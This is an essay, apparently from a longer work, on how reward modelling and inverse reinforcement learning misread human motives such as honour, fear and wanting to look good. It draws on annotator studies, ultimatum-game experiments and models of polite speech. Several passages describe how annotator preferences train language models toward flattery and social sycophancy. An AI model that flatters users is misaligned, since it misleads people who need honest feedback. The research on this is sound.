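The political scientist Robert Jervis examined this problem in the 1970s as the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If a neighbour mistakes a government's fear for greed and arms in response, that government has more reason to arm, and the two can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. If the neighbour mistakes greed for fear and disarms, it makes an attack more likely. It cannot safely test which motive it faces, because either arming or disarming could start a war.

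Governments' own accounts of their motives don't help much. The Greek historian Thucydides describes a debate in Sparta before its war with Athens began in 431 BC. Athenian envoys defended their empire by claiming that fear, honour and interest (in the translation quoted in ACOUP's *Collections*) had driven them to acquire and keep it. They said fear was the principal motive, and that honour and interest came later. But they were trying to dissuade the Spartans from punishing Athens, and fear is easier to excuse than greed. The speeches are also probably Thucydides' own compositions, based on what he thought the speakers had meant.

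ACOUP, a blog on ancient history, explains that the Greek words are more precise than the English ones. Thucydides' word for fear is *deos*, which can be a reasoned dread of something in the future, rather than *phobos*, an unreasoning panic. A learner could represent *deos* as a cost and a belief, but *phobos* would need a different decision rule. *Timē*, translated as honour, here means a reputation as a strong ally and a dangerous enemy. Athens wanted that reputation partly because it was useful, so in a reward function some of what the envoys called honour would count as fear or interest.

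Jervis suggested looking at the kind of weapon as well as the amount. Forts protect a frightened government but are of little use for seizing land, so a government that builds forts when it could have bought tanks is probably afraid. Buying tanks is weaker evidence that a government wants land, because a frightened government will buy them too if whoever attacks first has a large advantage.

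## What reward models learn from people who rate answers

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from things people do for their own reasons, such as driving to work or arming against a neighbour, while reward modelling starts from judgments that annotators are paid to make, often about answers to other people's questions. The reward model learns only which answer the annotators chose, though they may have wanted to pick the better one, enjoyed flattery, wanted to look fair or competent, or worried that a supervisor would reject their work.

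### How a wish for esteem becomes a score for quality

Suppose annotators submit their own poems and compare two replies to them. Reply A points out real weaknesses, and reply B praises the poem warmly. The annotators consider A more useful by 1 point, but the pleasure of being praised is worth 2.39 points to them. B is therefore ahead by 1.39 points, and at β = 1 they pick it 80% of the time. The reward model learns to score B above A by the same margin, ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

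The reward model treats the annotator's pleasure in being praised as a sign of the reply's quality, much as the learner in the £10 example treated pleasure in being seen to share as generosity. It has no information about who wrote the poem or how the annotator felt, so it scores replies higher for the praise itself. Developers then use that score to train a language model that answers everybody, including a poet who wants honest criticism before writing to a publisher.

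Adding ratings from people with nothing at stake may not be enough to correct this. When the same annotators compare replies to a stranger's poem, the praise isn't for them, and they pick A 73% of the time. But if half the comparisons concern their own poems and half strangers' poems, B still wins 53% of them. The reward model then scores B slightly higher, although the annotators thought A more useful every time.

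Fear of having work rejected can have a similar effect. Suppose every annotator privately thinks A is better by 1 point, but the platform pays only for picks that match another annotator's, and the payment is worth 4 points. If they expect others to pick B 80% of the time, picking B is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average, and picking A is worth 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. With a gap of 1.4, they pick B 80% of the time, as expected. Two of these annotators would agree 68% of the time, compared with 61% if they followed their own opinions, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of good data would prefer the frightened annotators.

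Annotators may prefer a confident answer for at least two reasons. An annotator who can't check a medical answer may believe, often sensibly, that confidence is a sign of knowledge. Or they may worry about looking ignorant if they reject an answer that sounds expert. In both cases the reward model learns to favour confidence, even when the answer is wrong.

These examples show how such motives would distort a reward model, but not how common the motives are. An experiment on a different task offers evidence that people give up accuracy to make a good impression. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could replace their own answers with an AI system's recommendations. When a recommendation differed from their first answer, people in the control group switched to it 79% of the time. Participants who knew that a member of the research team would review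 their use of the AI switched 6.9 percentage points less often and performed worse, even though everyone's bonus depended only on performance.

A learner that doesn't account for the reviewer would infer that these participants trusted the AI less. An annotator whose supervisor reads the ratings is in a similar position, although comparing two answers is different from deciding whether to accept advice.

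### Ratings without opinions

Annotators may also lack a preference that the reward model could learn. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many survey respondents who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF has the same problem, and they distinguish four kinds of response.

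They looked for each kind in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of replies from language models. In 44 cases, the same person rated an identical exchange with the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One person's ratings of the same exchange | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
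| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | 1 |

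These proportions apply only to ratings that had already proved inconsistent. In a wider set of 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about the exchange. They thought nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so they classed every inconsistency about greetings as a non-attitude.

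The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract says the removal also shifts the mean rating by more than 13 points out of 100, but the body of the paper describes that figure as the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6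 points.

The verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent annotators, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. The appendix doesn't explain how the 18.6% figure follows from these counts.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much ratings varied among prompts on one theme with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. An annotator who rates every prompt about weapons 80 therefore counts as very consistent, while one who rates a mild prompt about weapons 10 and a dangerous one 90 does not, even though the second may be reading more carefully. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether removing annotators who score as inconsistent would improve a reward model.

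If somebody rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 another, that is evidence of unstable responses rather than of concern for their image. The two are related, because survey researchers have found that people without an opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. That would explain why somebody rates the greeting at all, but not why the rating changes.

An annotator who cares a lot about their image may be perfectly consistent. Someone who marks every doubtful prompt as harmful to look responsible would pass any test that repeats or rewords the prompts. Removing inconsistent annotators would then increase that person's influence, and assuming a lower β for them instead would leave that person's ratings at full weight.

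### Playing differently to train an AI

People may also change their choices deliberately when they know that a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. Each of 213 participants accepted or refused 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the rest did.

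Participants might have refused unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 335 participants and told one group that only other people would meet the AI. This group also refused more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the group that expected to meet the AI.

A learner could mistake these refusals for spite. Suppose a person accepts $3 half the time in ordinary play, but only 30% of the time when training an AI. The learner from the £10 example assigns a value of 3 + 7w to accepting and 0 to refusing, so it infers w = −0.43 from the ordinary choices and w = −0.55 from the training choices. The lower w would imply that training an AI makes people more spiteful, even if they refused the money so that strangers would get fairer offers.

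People who change their choices to train an AI can keep making the new choices after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people refused unfair offers in order to train an AI. When the researchers invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI kept refusing unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that refusing had become a habit. If so, a developer can't find out what annotators would normally choose just by telling them that the training has finished.

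In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. Those who expected to make offers to the AI later could earn more by accepting low offers during training, because this would teach it to do the same. They refused unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI, rather than working out what would pay best.

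### Better values or a display

WashU's own account of this research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), contains two explanations. It says participants changed their behaviour to "appear more fair and just", but Treiman also describes a motivation to train AI for fairness. People with this second motive want the AI to be fair whether or not anyone is watching.

The behaviour of the group that trained an AI only for other people supports the second explanation, because its members could not expect better offers from that AI. But Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might train an AI to be fair in the hope that others will do the same for them.

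Display may also explain some of the change in the 2023 experiments. Participants who were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a message that the offer would train an AI. The control group saw neither. The picture may have made participants feel watched, and a group that saw it without the instruction about training would have helped to show how much of the change came from that feeling. The experiments had no such group.

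Participants also gave up little money to look fair. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round and nothing otherwise. People might accept many more unfair offers if refusing cost them a day's pay.

Experiments with the dictator game point to a more selfish motive. In *Artificial intelligence ethics and intergenerational responsibility* (2023), participants' choices trained an algorithm that would affect later participants' payments. People who knew this were more generous only when the algorithm might also harm them. This result is hard to reconcile with Treiman's second experiment, though the games differ. Dictators have to give money away to teach generosity, while responders who refuse an unfair offer also get to punish the person who made it.

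The number of people who train an AI may also affect what it learns. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decision affected what an algorithm learned. When more people shared responsibility, they showed less concern for others in their choices, and the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions. An annotator who contributes a few hundred ratings to an enormous dataset may therefore feel little responsibility for the result and make less effort to teach the AI anything.

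Together, the ultimatum-game studies make simple greed an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether people want fairness or want to look fair. In either case, people choose differently when their choices go into a training set than they otherwise would.

### Saving the user's face

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word *face* for the favourable image that people try to maintain in front of others. A language model can protect a user's face by reassuring someone who has behaved badly, or by describing a hopeless business plan as ambitious. Cheng and colleagues called this *social sycophancy* in a 2025 paper of that name. The term is broader than ordinary sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with a user's stated opinions.

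Ratings could encourage a model to praise a user's poem, since annotators who enjoy praise score it higher. But annotators may also favour a gentle reply because they care about the user's feelings, and people often speak gently when no rater rewards them for it.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, studied this balance with a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people. The speaker has to comment on something the listener has made, such as a cake, and chooses words by the Boltzmann rule. The value of each phrase is

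utility = a × informational + b × social + c × presentational

where a, b and c are weights. The informational term is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the speaker's true opinion. The social term is the number of stars the listener will think the cake deserves. The presentational term, which is an image concern, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener credits the speaker with the intended balance of honesty and kindness.

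An invented example with a one-star cake shows how the first two terms compete when both weights are 1:

| Phrase | Chance that the baker infers one star | Stars the baker expects on average | Informational + social |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 90% | 1.1 | −0.11 + 1.1 = 0.99 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.5 | −1.20 + 2.5 = 1.30 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −4.61 + 4.8 = 0.19 |

"Not amazing" scores highest because it spares the baker's feelings without completely hiding the truth. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, people who wanted to be both informative and kind used this kind of indirect language more often when describing bad work. The presentational term can raise the score further, since the baker may notice that the speaker was trying to be kind.

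Murthy and colleagues gave language models similar scenes with eight possible phrases and estimated the weights that best explained the models' choices. Among commercial models from early 2025, versions that reason step by step before answering tended to project more concern for being informative, relative to being kind, than versions that don't.

The researchers also trained two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and measured the weights throughout training. For feedback, they used HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, which is synthetic. Some training runs used a separate reward model, and others adjusted the language model directly from the comparisons.

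Models trained on HH-RLHF put more weight on the social term and less on the informational term than models trained on UltraFeedback. We would expect this if human annotators reward kindness, but the two datasets also cover different kinds of request. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training method, and the largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Differences between the datasets may have been larger than they appeared, because the separate reward model had been trained on parts of both.

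Murthy and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic model would put a lot of weight on looking kind and little on informing or actually pleasing the listener. They found no strong example among the models they tested. However, the models chose among eight short phrases about a cake, so the test couldn't show whether they would write a long reply that avoids the main problem. The weights also describe the models' answers, not the annotators, so a high social weight could come from annotators who like flattery, from annotators who think users deserve kindness, or from the text the model learned from before anyone rated its answers.

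### When one answer is plainly better

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve plain differences in quality and probably reflect stable preferences. If one answer fixes a bug in a program and the other doesn't, an annotator has little reason to choose the wrong one. The researchers are concerned with questions about harm, politics or emotional support, which they think matter more and more in AI alignment.

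The poem example partly supports the reply. If reply A were better by 5 points instead of 1, the same pleasure in being praised would reduce its lead to 2.61, and annotators would still pick it 93% of the time. The pleasure changes which answer they usually pick only when the difference in quality is less than 2.39 points. Such small differences may become more common as language models improve, because two good answers can differ mainly in tone.

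A reward model that has learned to favour both correctness and praise will score a correct answer above a flattering wrong one, but adding a compliment to the correct answer will still raise its score by 2.39 points. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score by adding compliments to answers that were already correct.

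## Whether the utility-maximising assumption is to blame

A reward model that scores praise as quality makes much the same mistake as a learner that takes vanity for generosity. Critics often blame the assumption that people maximise utility. The case that the methods misread non-material motives has five steps:

1. Honour, status, fear and other non-material motives shape many choices.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling explain choices by a reward that depends only on the features the analyst supplies.
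3. If the features leave out a motive, the methods credit its influence to the features that are present.
4. More data of the same kind do not correct the mistake.
5. The mistake matters once circumstances change.

None of the five steps requires people to maximise anything. A program that copied the person in the £10 example, without inferring any reward, would also keep splitting the money 80% of the time after the audience had left. Blaming maximisation takes a further argument, and the five steps also need some corrections.

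### How well the five steps hold up

Non-material motives shape some choices. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) describes six dictator games with identical payoffs that differed only in the verb used for the options. Altruistic choices ranged from 5% with "boost" to 29% with "steal". But most people chose selfishly whichever verb they read, and most of the Indonesian bank's customers declined whether they were offered the platinum card or the plain one. So the first step is true in some settings but may be nearly false in others, such as buying petrol.

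The second step is true by construction, though the analyst can supply any information that has been recorded. It is easy to leave out the past. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a reward added up moment by moment can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the state includes the relevant history. If someone pays a friend £50 because they promised to, but the state contains only their two bank balances, the payment looks like a gift.

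The third step is too strong. Suppose someone wants to avoid a colleague who picks one of two equally good cafés at random each day. They look through the window and nearly always go to the café where the colleague isn't. A learner that records only where they eat sees them in each café half the time, so it infers no preference and mistakes a steady dislike for randomness. The learner attributes a missing motive to a recorded feature only when the two go together, as being seen and sharing did in the £10 example.

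More data of the same kind can make things worse by making the learner more confident in a wrong estimate. If the person splits the money in 80 of 100 watched choices, the learner's 95% interval for w runs from about 1.18 to 1.38. With 8,000 of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 1.27 and 1.29, but the true value is still 0.

Finally, the mistake can matter even if conditions stay the same, because a machine may use the inferred reward to decide what would benefit the person. With these corrections, the argument is a good reason to record more conditions and vary them.

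### Envy as one more term

Defenders of utility say that it was always meant to cover more than money. Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who applied economic analysis to crime and marriage, said in his 1992 Nobel lecture that people maximise welfare as they conceive it, whether they are selfish, altruistic, loyal or spiteful. On this view, honour or envy is a term in the reward function like any other.

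Stuart Russell treats pride and envy this way in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Suppose Alice cares about Bob, but it also hurts her when he is better off than she is and pleases her when he is worse off. Then

Alice's utility = A + c × B − e × (B − A) + p × (A − B)

where A and B are Alice's and Bob's own well-being, and c, e and p measure her care, envy and pride. Collecting the terms gives

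Alice's utility = (1 + e + p) × A + (c − e − p) × B

With c = 0.3, e = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 1.7A − 0.4B. A woman with no envy or pride who mildly wished Bob harm (c ≈ −0.24) would have the same ranking of outcomes. Russell concludes that, mathematically, pride and envy work in roughly the same way as sadism.

A utility function can include a term for envy, but the learner still has to estimate how large that term is. It also needs situations in which envy and malice lead to different choices.

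The delivery game supports the defence. Adding an image term made the model fit people's choices much better, even though the players in the model still chose by the Boltzmann rule. The defence fits fear less well, because somebody who panics at the sight of a drop and turns back may not be weighing anything.

### Sen's polite guest

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known case against the standard view in *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. Someone who pays to stop torture because knowing about it makes them miserable acts from sympathy, and stopping it makes them feel better. Someone whose feelings aren't affected, but who pays because they think torture is wrong and expects to be worse off for it, acts from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, considers sympathy the lesser threat to orthodox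 theory. A utility function can include other people's welfare without changing the rest of the theory.

A reward function can also give the committed person's payment a high number, but that number no longer measures what the person gains. Suppose somebody splits the £10 purely from duty, and w = 1.28 fits their choices. A machine finds a charity that will give the stranger £5, and counts the gift as worth 6.40 to the person. But the person may have felt obliged only to share their own windfall, and may gain nothing from the charity's gift.

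Commitment therefore undermines the use of choices to measure welfare more than it undermines the assumption that people maximise. *Rational Fools* argues that, however one defines rationality, the main issue is the assumption that people pursue self-interest in every act.

Sen's example of a polite guest challenges the assumption more directly. The guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing from a bowl of one, despite wanting the apple, because it would be rude to take the last. No fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" can produce both choices.

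The Boltzmann rule can't produce these choices either. Under this rule, adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. Suppose the guest takes the only apple 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Adding a second, identical apple can raise the odds of taking an apple only to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If the guest actually takes one 90% of the time when there are two, a learner trained on equal numbers of both situations fits a value of −0.35 for an apple, relative to 0 for taking nothing. It predicts that the guest takes an apple 41% of the time when there is one and 59% when there are two, and the negative value implies that the guest slightly prefers nothing to an apple. In fact, the guest values an apple at about 1.5 but minds taking the last one enough to subtract about 3.7.

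### What it costs to redescribe the options

The obvious repair is to count "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking an apple and leaving another", which fits both rates exactly. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argues that maximising can accommodate such cases if "appropriately formulated", but that the regularities of choice in standard models then need significant modification. Pattanaik and Xu (2009) develop a general framework for rational choice that accommodates criticisms of the usual consistency conditions.

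Redescribing the options can also make the theory untestable. Suppose a guest chooses one fruit from every menu of two or three fruits out of an apple, a banana and a cherry. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns of choice, and only 6 of them fit a fixed ranking, so the guest's choices could easily refute the theory that the guest has such a ranking. If the analyst may treat an apple next to a banana as a different thing from an apple next to a cherry, all 24 patterns fit some fixed ranking. No choice could then count against the theory, and it would not predict the guest's choice from a menu they have not yet seen.

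A redescription is useful if it applies to more than the case that prompted it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain a person's choices by the properties that matter to them, which can include properties of the situation. If the property here is "being the last one", the guest should also leave the last pear and the last slice of cake. If the host says there are more apples in the kitchen, the guest should take the one in the bowl.

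That last prediction would help to rule out another explanation. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. The diner switches because a restaurant that serves frogs' legs probably has a good cook, not out of politeness. Similarly, a guest might leave the last apple because they suspect everyone else has rejected it. This guest would still leave it after hearing about the apples in the kitchen.

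Utility maximisation can therefore still explain the polite guest's choices. But the explanation is worth little unless the analyst says in advance which properties count and then checks them on new menus.

### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences carry too little meaning even when they don't change with the menu of options. They call preference a *thin* concept because it ranks one option above another without saying why. Words such as "honest" or "beautiful" are *thick* because they describe something as well as judging it. Honour is thick in this sense. Someone who prefers to answer an insult may do so because of what it meant and who heard it, and those reasons affect what they would do next time.

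Without some restriction on the utility function, any behaviour can be described as maximising utility. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite the point that even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function.

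They think the reply that values can be features of a reward function has considerable merit but is insufficient, partly because many values are hard to reduce to a measurement. To judge whether an act was helpful, an observer has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. Judging whether an act was dishonourable seems at least as hard.

They also argue that people can't always put their values on one scale. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. A learner that sees people like this choose each country half the time will infer that they are indifferent. Slightly improving one option could distinguish the two cases. At β = 1 per pound, adding £1 to one of two equally valued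 options should raise its share of choices to 73%. If the person can't compare the options at all, the extra pound probably won't make them prefer that option.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the single utility with a three-stage model. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value, then weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and finally decides. An insulted man might judge each response by his safety and by his honour before trading the two off. The last stage still produces behaviour that approximately satisfies the resulting preferences, so the dispute is mainly about whether people base every choice on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have not tested their model against behaviour.

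Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want a better account of error than the Boltzmann rule. *Resource rationality* explains biases as the sensible use of limited time and computing power. For example, people may overweight extreme events because they can recall only a few cases, and recalling the important ones is more useful. This might explain why someone overestimates the danger of a bridge after a vivid accident. Resource rationality also limits which planners a learner needs to consider, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the identification problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

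They would keep reward functions for choices where people readily make trade-offs, such as price against quality when buying groceries or time against comfort when planning a trip. A learned reward can work well there, but they think it is unlikely to carry over to other contexts. For general assistants, they favour standards fitted to social roles.

### What alignment papers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far researchers rely on preferences. They started from four highly cited papers, including the one in which Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from human comparisons, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept 94 after discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two annotators from the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

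One review found that 79% of the papers it covered neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". Of these papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, 87% used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, and 91% did not specify whose values the system should follow. Researchers who treat a preference as a value have little reason to ask whether an annotator chose an answer because it was better or because it was flattering.

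The percentages are less precise than they look. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the 15 figures in their table average 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed 53% of the time on whether a paper described values thinly or thickly. Smart and colleagues say they do not claim to have built an objective survey.

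The sample also favours reward modelling. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them are likely to use it. Smart and colleagues accept that this makes the 87% unsurprising, since utility maximisation is built into RLHF.

The review goes too far in citing Becker for the view that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested, because he explicitly allowed for altruism and spite. It shows that alignment researchers seldom explain what they mean by values. But it did not test whether their methods misread people's motives, so it can't show that the utility-maximising assumption causes such misreadings.

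### If the predictions are right

Some economists would say that motives are irrelevant. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economists study choices, and that a utility function is just a compact description of them. On this view, evidence about feelings or brain activity can't refute a utility function, because the function doesn't describe either. If w = 1.28 predicts what somebody does, asking whether they are really generous adds nothing.

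But splitting money in private is also a choice, and w = 1.28 predicts it very badly. That reward function is therefore wrong by Gul and Pesendorfer's own standard, without any appeal to psychology. Their argument makes motives irrelevant only if two explanations predict the same choice in every situation a person could face. Analysts never have data on all of those situations, so they have to guess which explanation will hold in new conditions. Psychological evidence can guide that guess even if choices remain the final test.

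Gul and Pesendorfer also say that standard economics has no therapeutic ambition, meaning that it does not try to judge or improve people's goals. An economist can forecast demand for credit cards without doing either. A machine that manages someone's money has to decide what would serve that person, and a correct forecast of their public behaviour may not be enough to decide this.

### What language models expect of people

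A newer reply is that nobody needs to list pride, envy and shame as features, because language models have already learned about these motives from human writing. The evidence on how well the models predict people is less encouraging.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's actual choices on 9,831 problems involving gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

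In a second task, the models saw 47 choices, such as somebody taking one sweet instead of two others, and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how people expect others to behave more closely than how people actually behave. A model asked why somebody shared £10 may likewise give the answer most onlookers would give, which may be wrong.

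These experiments used models from 2024, and later work has found similar problems in newer ones. In the "beauty contest" game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often lose because they expect too much logic from human opponents. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models tested. The models aren't perfectly logical themselves. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) reports that every model failed to play the dominant strategy in a two-player version, where the lower number always wins if the fraction is below one.

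The dictator games with different verbs come closer to honour and status than gambles or number games, which have little to do with either. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would make people more altruistic, but it failed to predict that "boost" would make them less so. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) describes evidence that language models divide money more fairly than people do when they play such games themselves, and that differences from human play persist across model generations and prompting strategies. A model's own choices need not match its predictions about people, but a researcher who used those choices as a stand-in for people's would overestimate how generous people are.

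Models may make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a treat, as people do. The paper tested the theory that people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. An analyst who looked only at how often the models chose the premium version would have missed this difference.

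Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs. If that pattern extends to fear, a model might be better at representing how much somebody dislikes an accident than how much they overestimate its likelihood.

Language models can still suggest motives that an analyst has overlooked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building the language models' knowledge of words such as "helpful" into a more structured model of how people decide. To explain why somebody split the £10, such a model would still need data on whether anyone was watching.

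## Inference models that include reputation, fairness and fear

An analyst who suspects that people share money partly to look generous can add that motive to the reward function and infer its weight along with those of the other motives. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) did this for *Golden Balls*, a British television game show.

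### Split or steal

At the end of the show, two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they can make each other promises in front of a studio audience.

A player who cares only about money has no reason to split, because stealing pays twice as much if the other player splits and makes no difference if the other player steals. Real players split about half the time, according to an earlier study that Houlihan and colleagues cite.

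Their model starts with an anonymous version of the game, in which the value of an outcome to a player is

base value = m × money − b × (how far ahead) − α × (how far behind)

where m, b and α are weights between 0 and 1. The last two terms come from Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The model puts all the amounts on a logarithmic scale, so that an extra dollar counts for less in a large pot, and measures winnings against what the player expected to win. The player averages over what the other might do, using their own estimate of the chance of a split, and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

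Here is an invented example with a £10 pot and no logarithms. Two players both have m = 1 and α = 0, and each thinks the other is 70% likely to split. The fair player has b = 0.7. Splitting is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to them and stealing is worth 0.7 × (10 − 7) = 2.1, so at β = 1 they split 80% of the time. The greedy player has b = 0, so stealing is worth 7 to them and they split only 3% of the time.

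The model then adds the audience. The player works out what a rational observer would conclude about m, b and α from each choice, and adds this to the base value:

reputation = −r₁ × inferred m × pot + r₂ × inferred b × pot + r₃ × inferred α × pot

The weights r₁, r₂ and r₃ measure how much the player wants to seem uninterested in money, unwilling to take advantage of others, and unwilling to let others take advantage of them. The third wish is close to honour in the strict sense.

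In the example, suppose the observer initially thinks the player is equally likely to be fair or greedy. A split raises the probability of "fair" to 96%, so the average inferred b is 0.68. A steal lowers the probability to 17% and the average to 0.12. With a £10 pot, the difference between these averages is worth about 5.6. A greedy player with r₂ = 0.88 therefore gains 4.9 in reputation by splitting, which changes splitting from 3.5 worse than stealing to 1.4 better. In public, this player splits 80% of the time, as often as the fair player.

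### Working back from one choice

To infer motives, the model applies Bayes' rule:

P(weights and belief, given the choice) ∝ P(choice, given the weights and belief) × P(weights and belief)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", the belief is the player's estimate of what the other will do, and the last term is the prior, meaning how likely each combination seemed before the choice.

Suppose the analyst thinks a player is equally likely to be fair, greedy, or greedy but concerned with reputation. After one public split, the probability of plain greed falls from 33% to 2%, and the other two explanations rise to 49% each. The split doesn't favour either of them, because both types split 80% of the time. If the analyst had initially thought that fair players were three times as common as greedy players concerned with reputation, they would still think so afterwards. Adding reputation to the model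 lets the analyst consider it as a motive, but after a choice like this one, its probability relative to fairness still depends entirely on the prior.

Raising the stakes may not distinguish the fair player from the image-conscious one either. In the £10 example, the pleasure of being seen to share was worth a fixed £6.39, so doubling the sum revealed it. Houlihan and colleagues instead assume that reputation matters more when the pot is larger. Under that assumption, doubling the pot to £20 makes the fair player split 94% of the time and the image-conscious player 99%.

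A decision to steal is ambiguous too, because it may come from distrust. If the opponent steals, the player gets nothing either way, but stealing too keeps the opponent from taking the whole pot. Suppose a player with b = 0.7 minds being behind just as much (α = 0.7). They split 82% of the time if they are 95% sure that the other will split, and 8% of the time if they think the chance is 50%. A learner whose model treats every player as trusting would wrongly attribute this player's distrustful steals to greed.

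### What the human judges added

Houlihan and colleagues compared the model with people recruited online, who read about a single choice and rated the player's motives. These raters thought players who stole cared more about money and about seeming hard to exploit, while players who split cared more about not taking an unfair share. The model's inferences were very similar.

The researchers then asked how players would feel when they learned the result, across 20 emotions including joy, guilt and envy. The model compares the outcome with what the player wanted, what they expected and what might have happened instead. It converts these comparisons into emotions using weights learned from 554 judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its predictions scored 0.854 against those of another 1,512 judges, who had also seen a photograph and a short description of each player.

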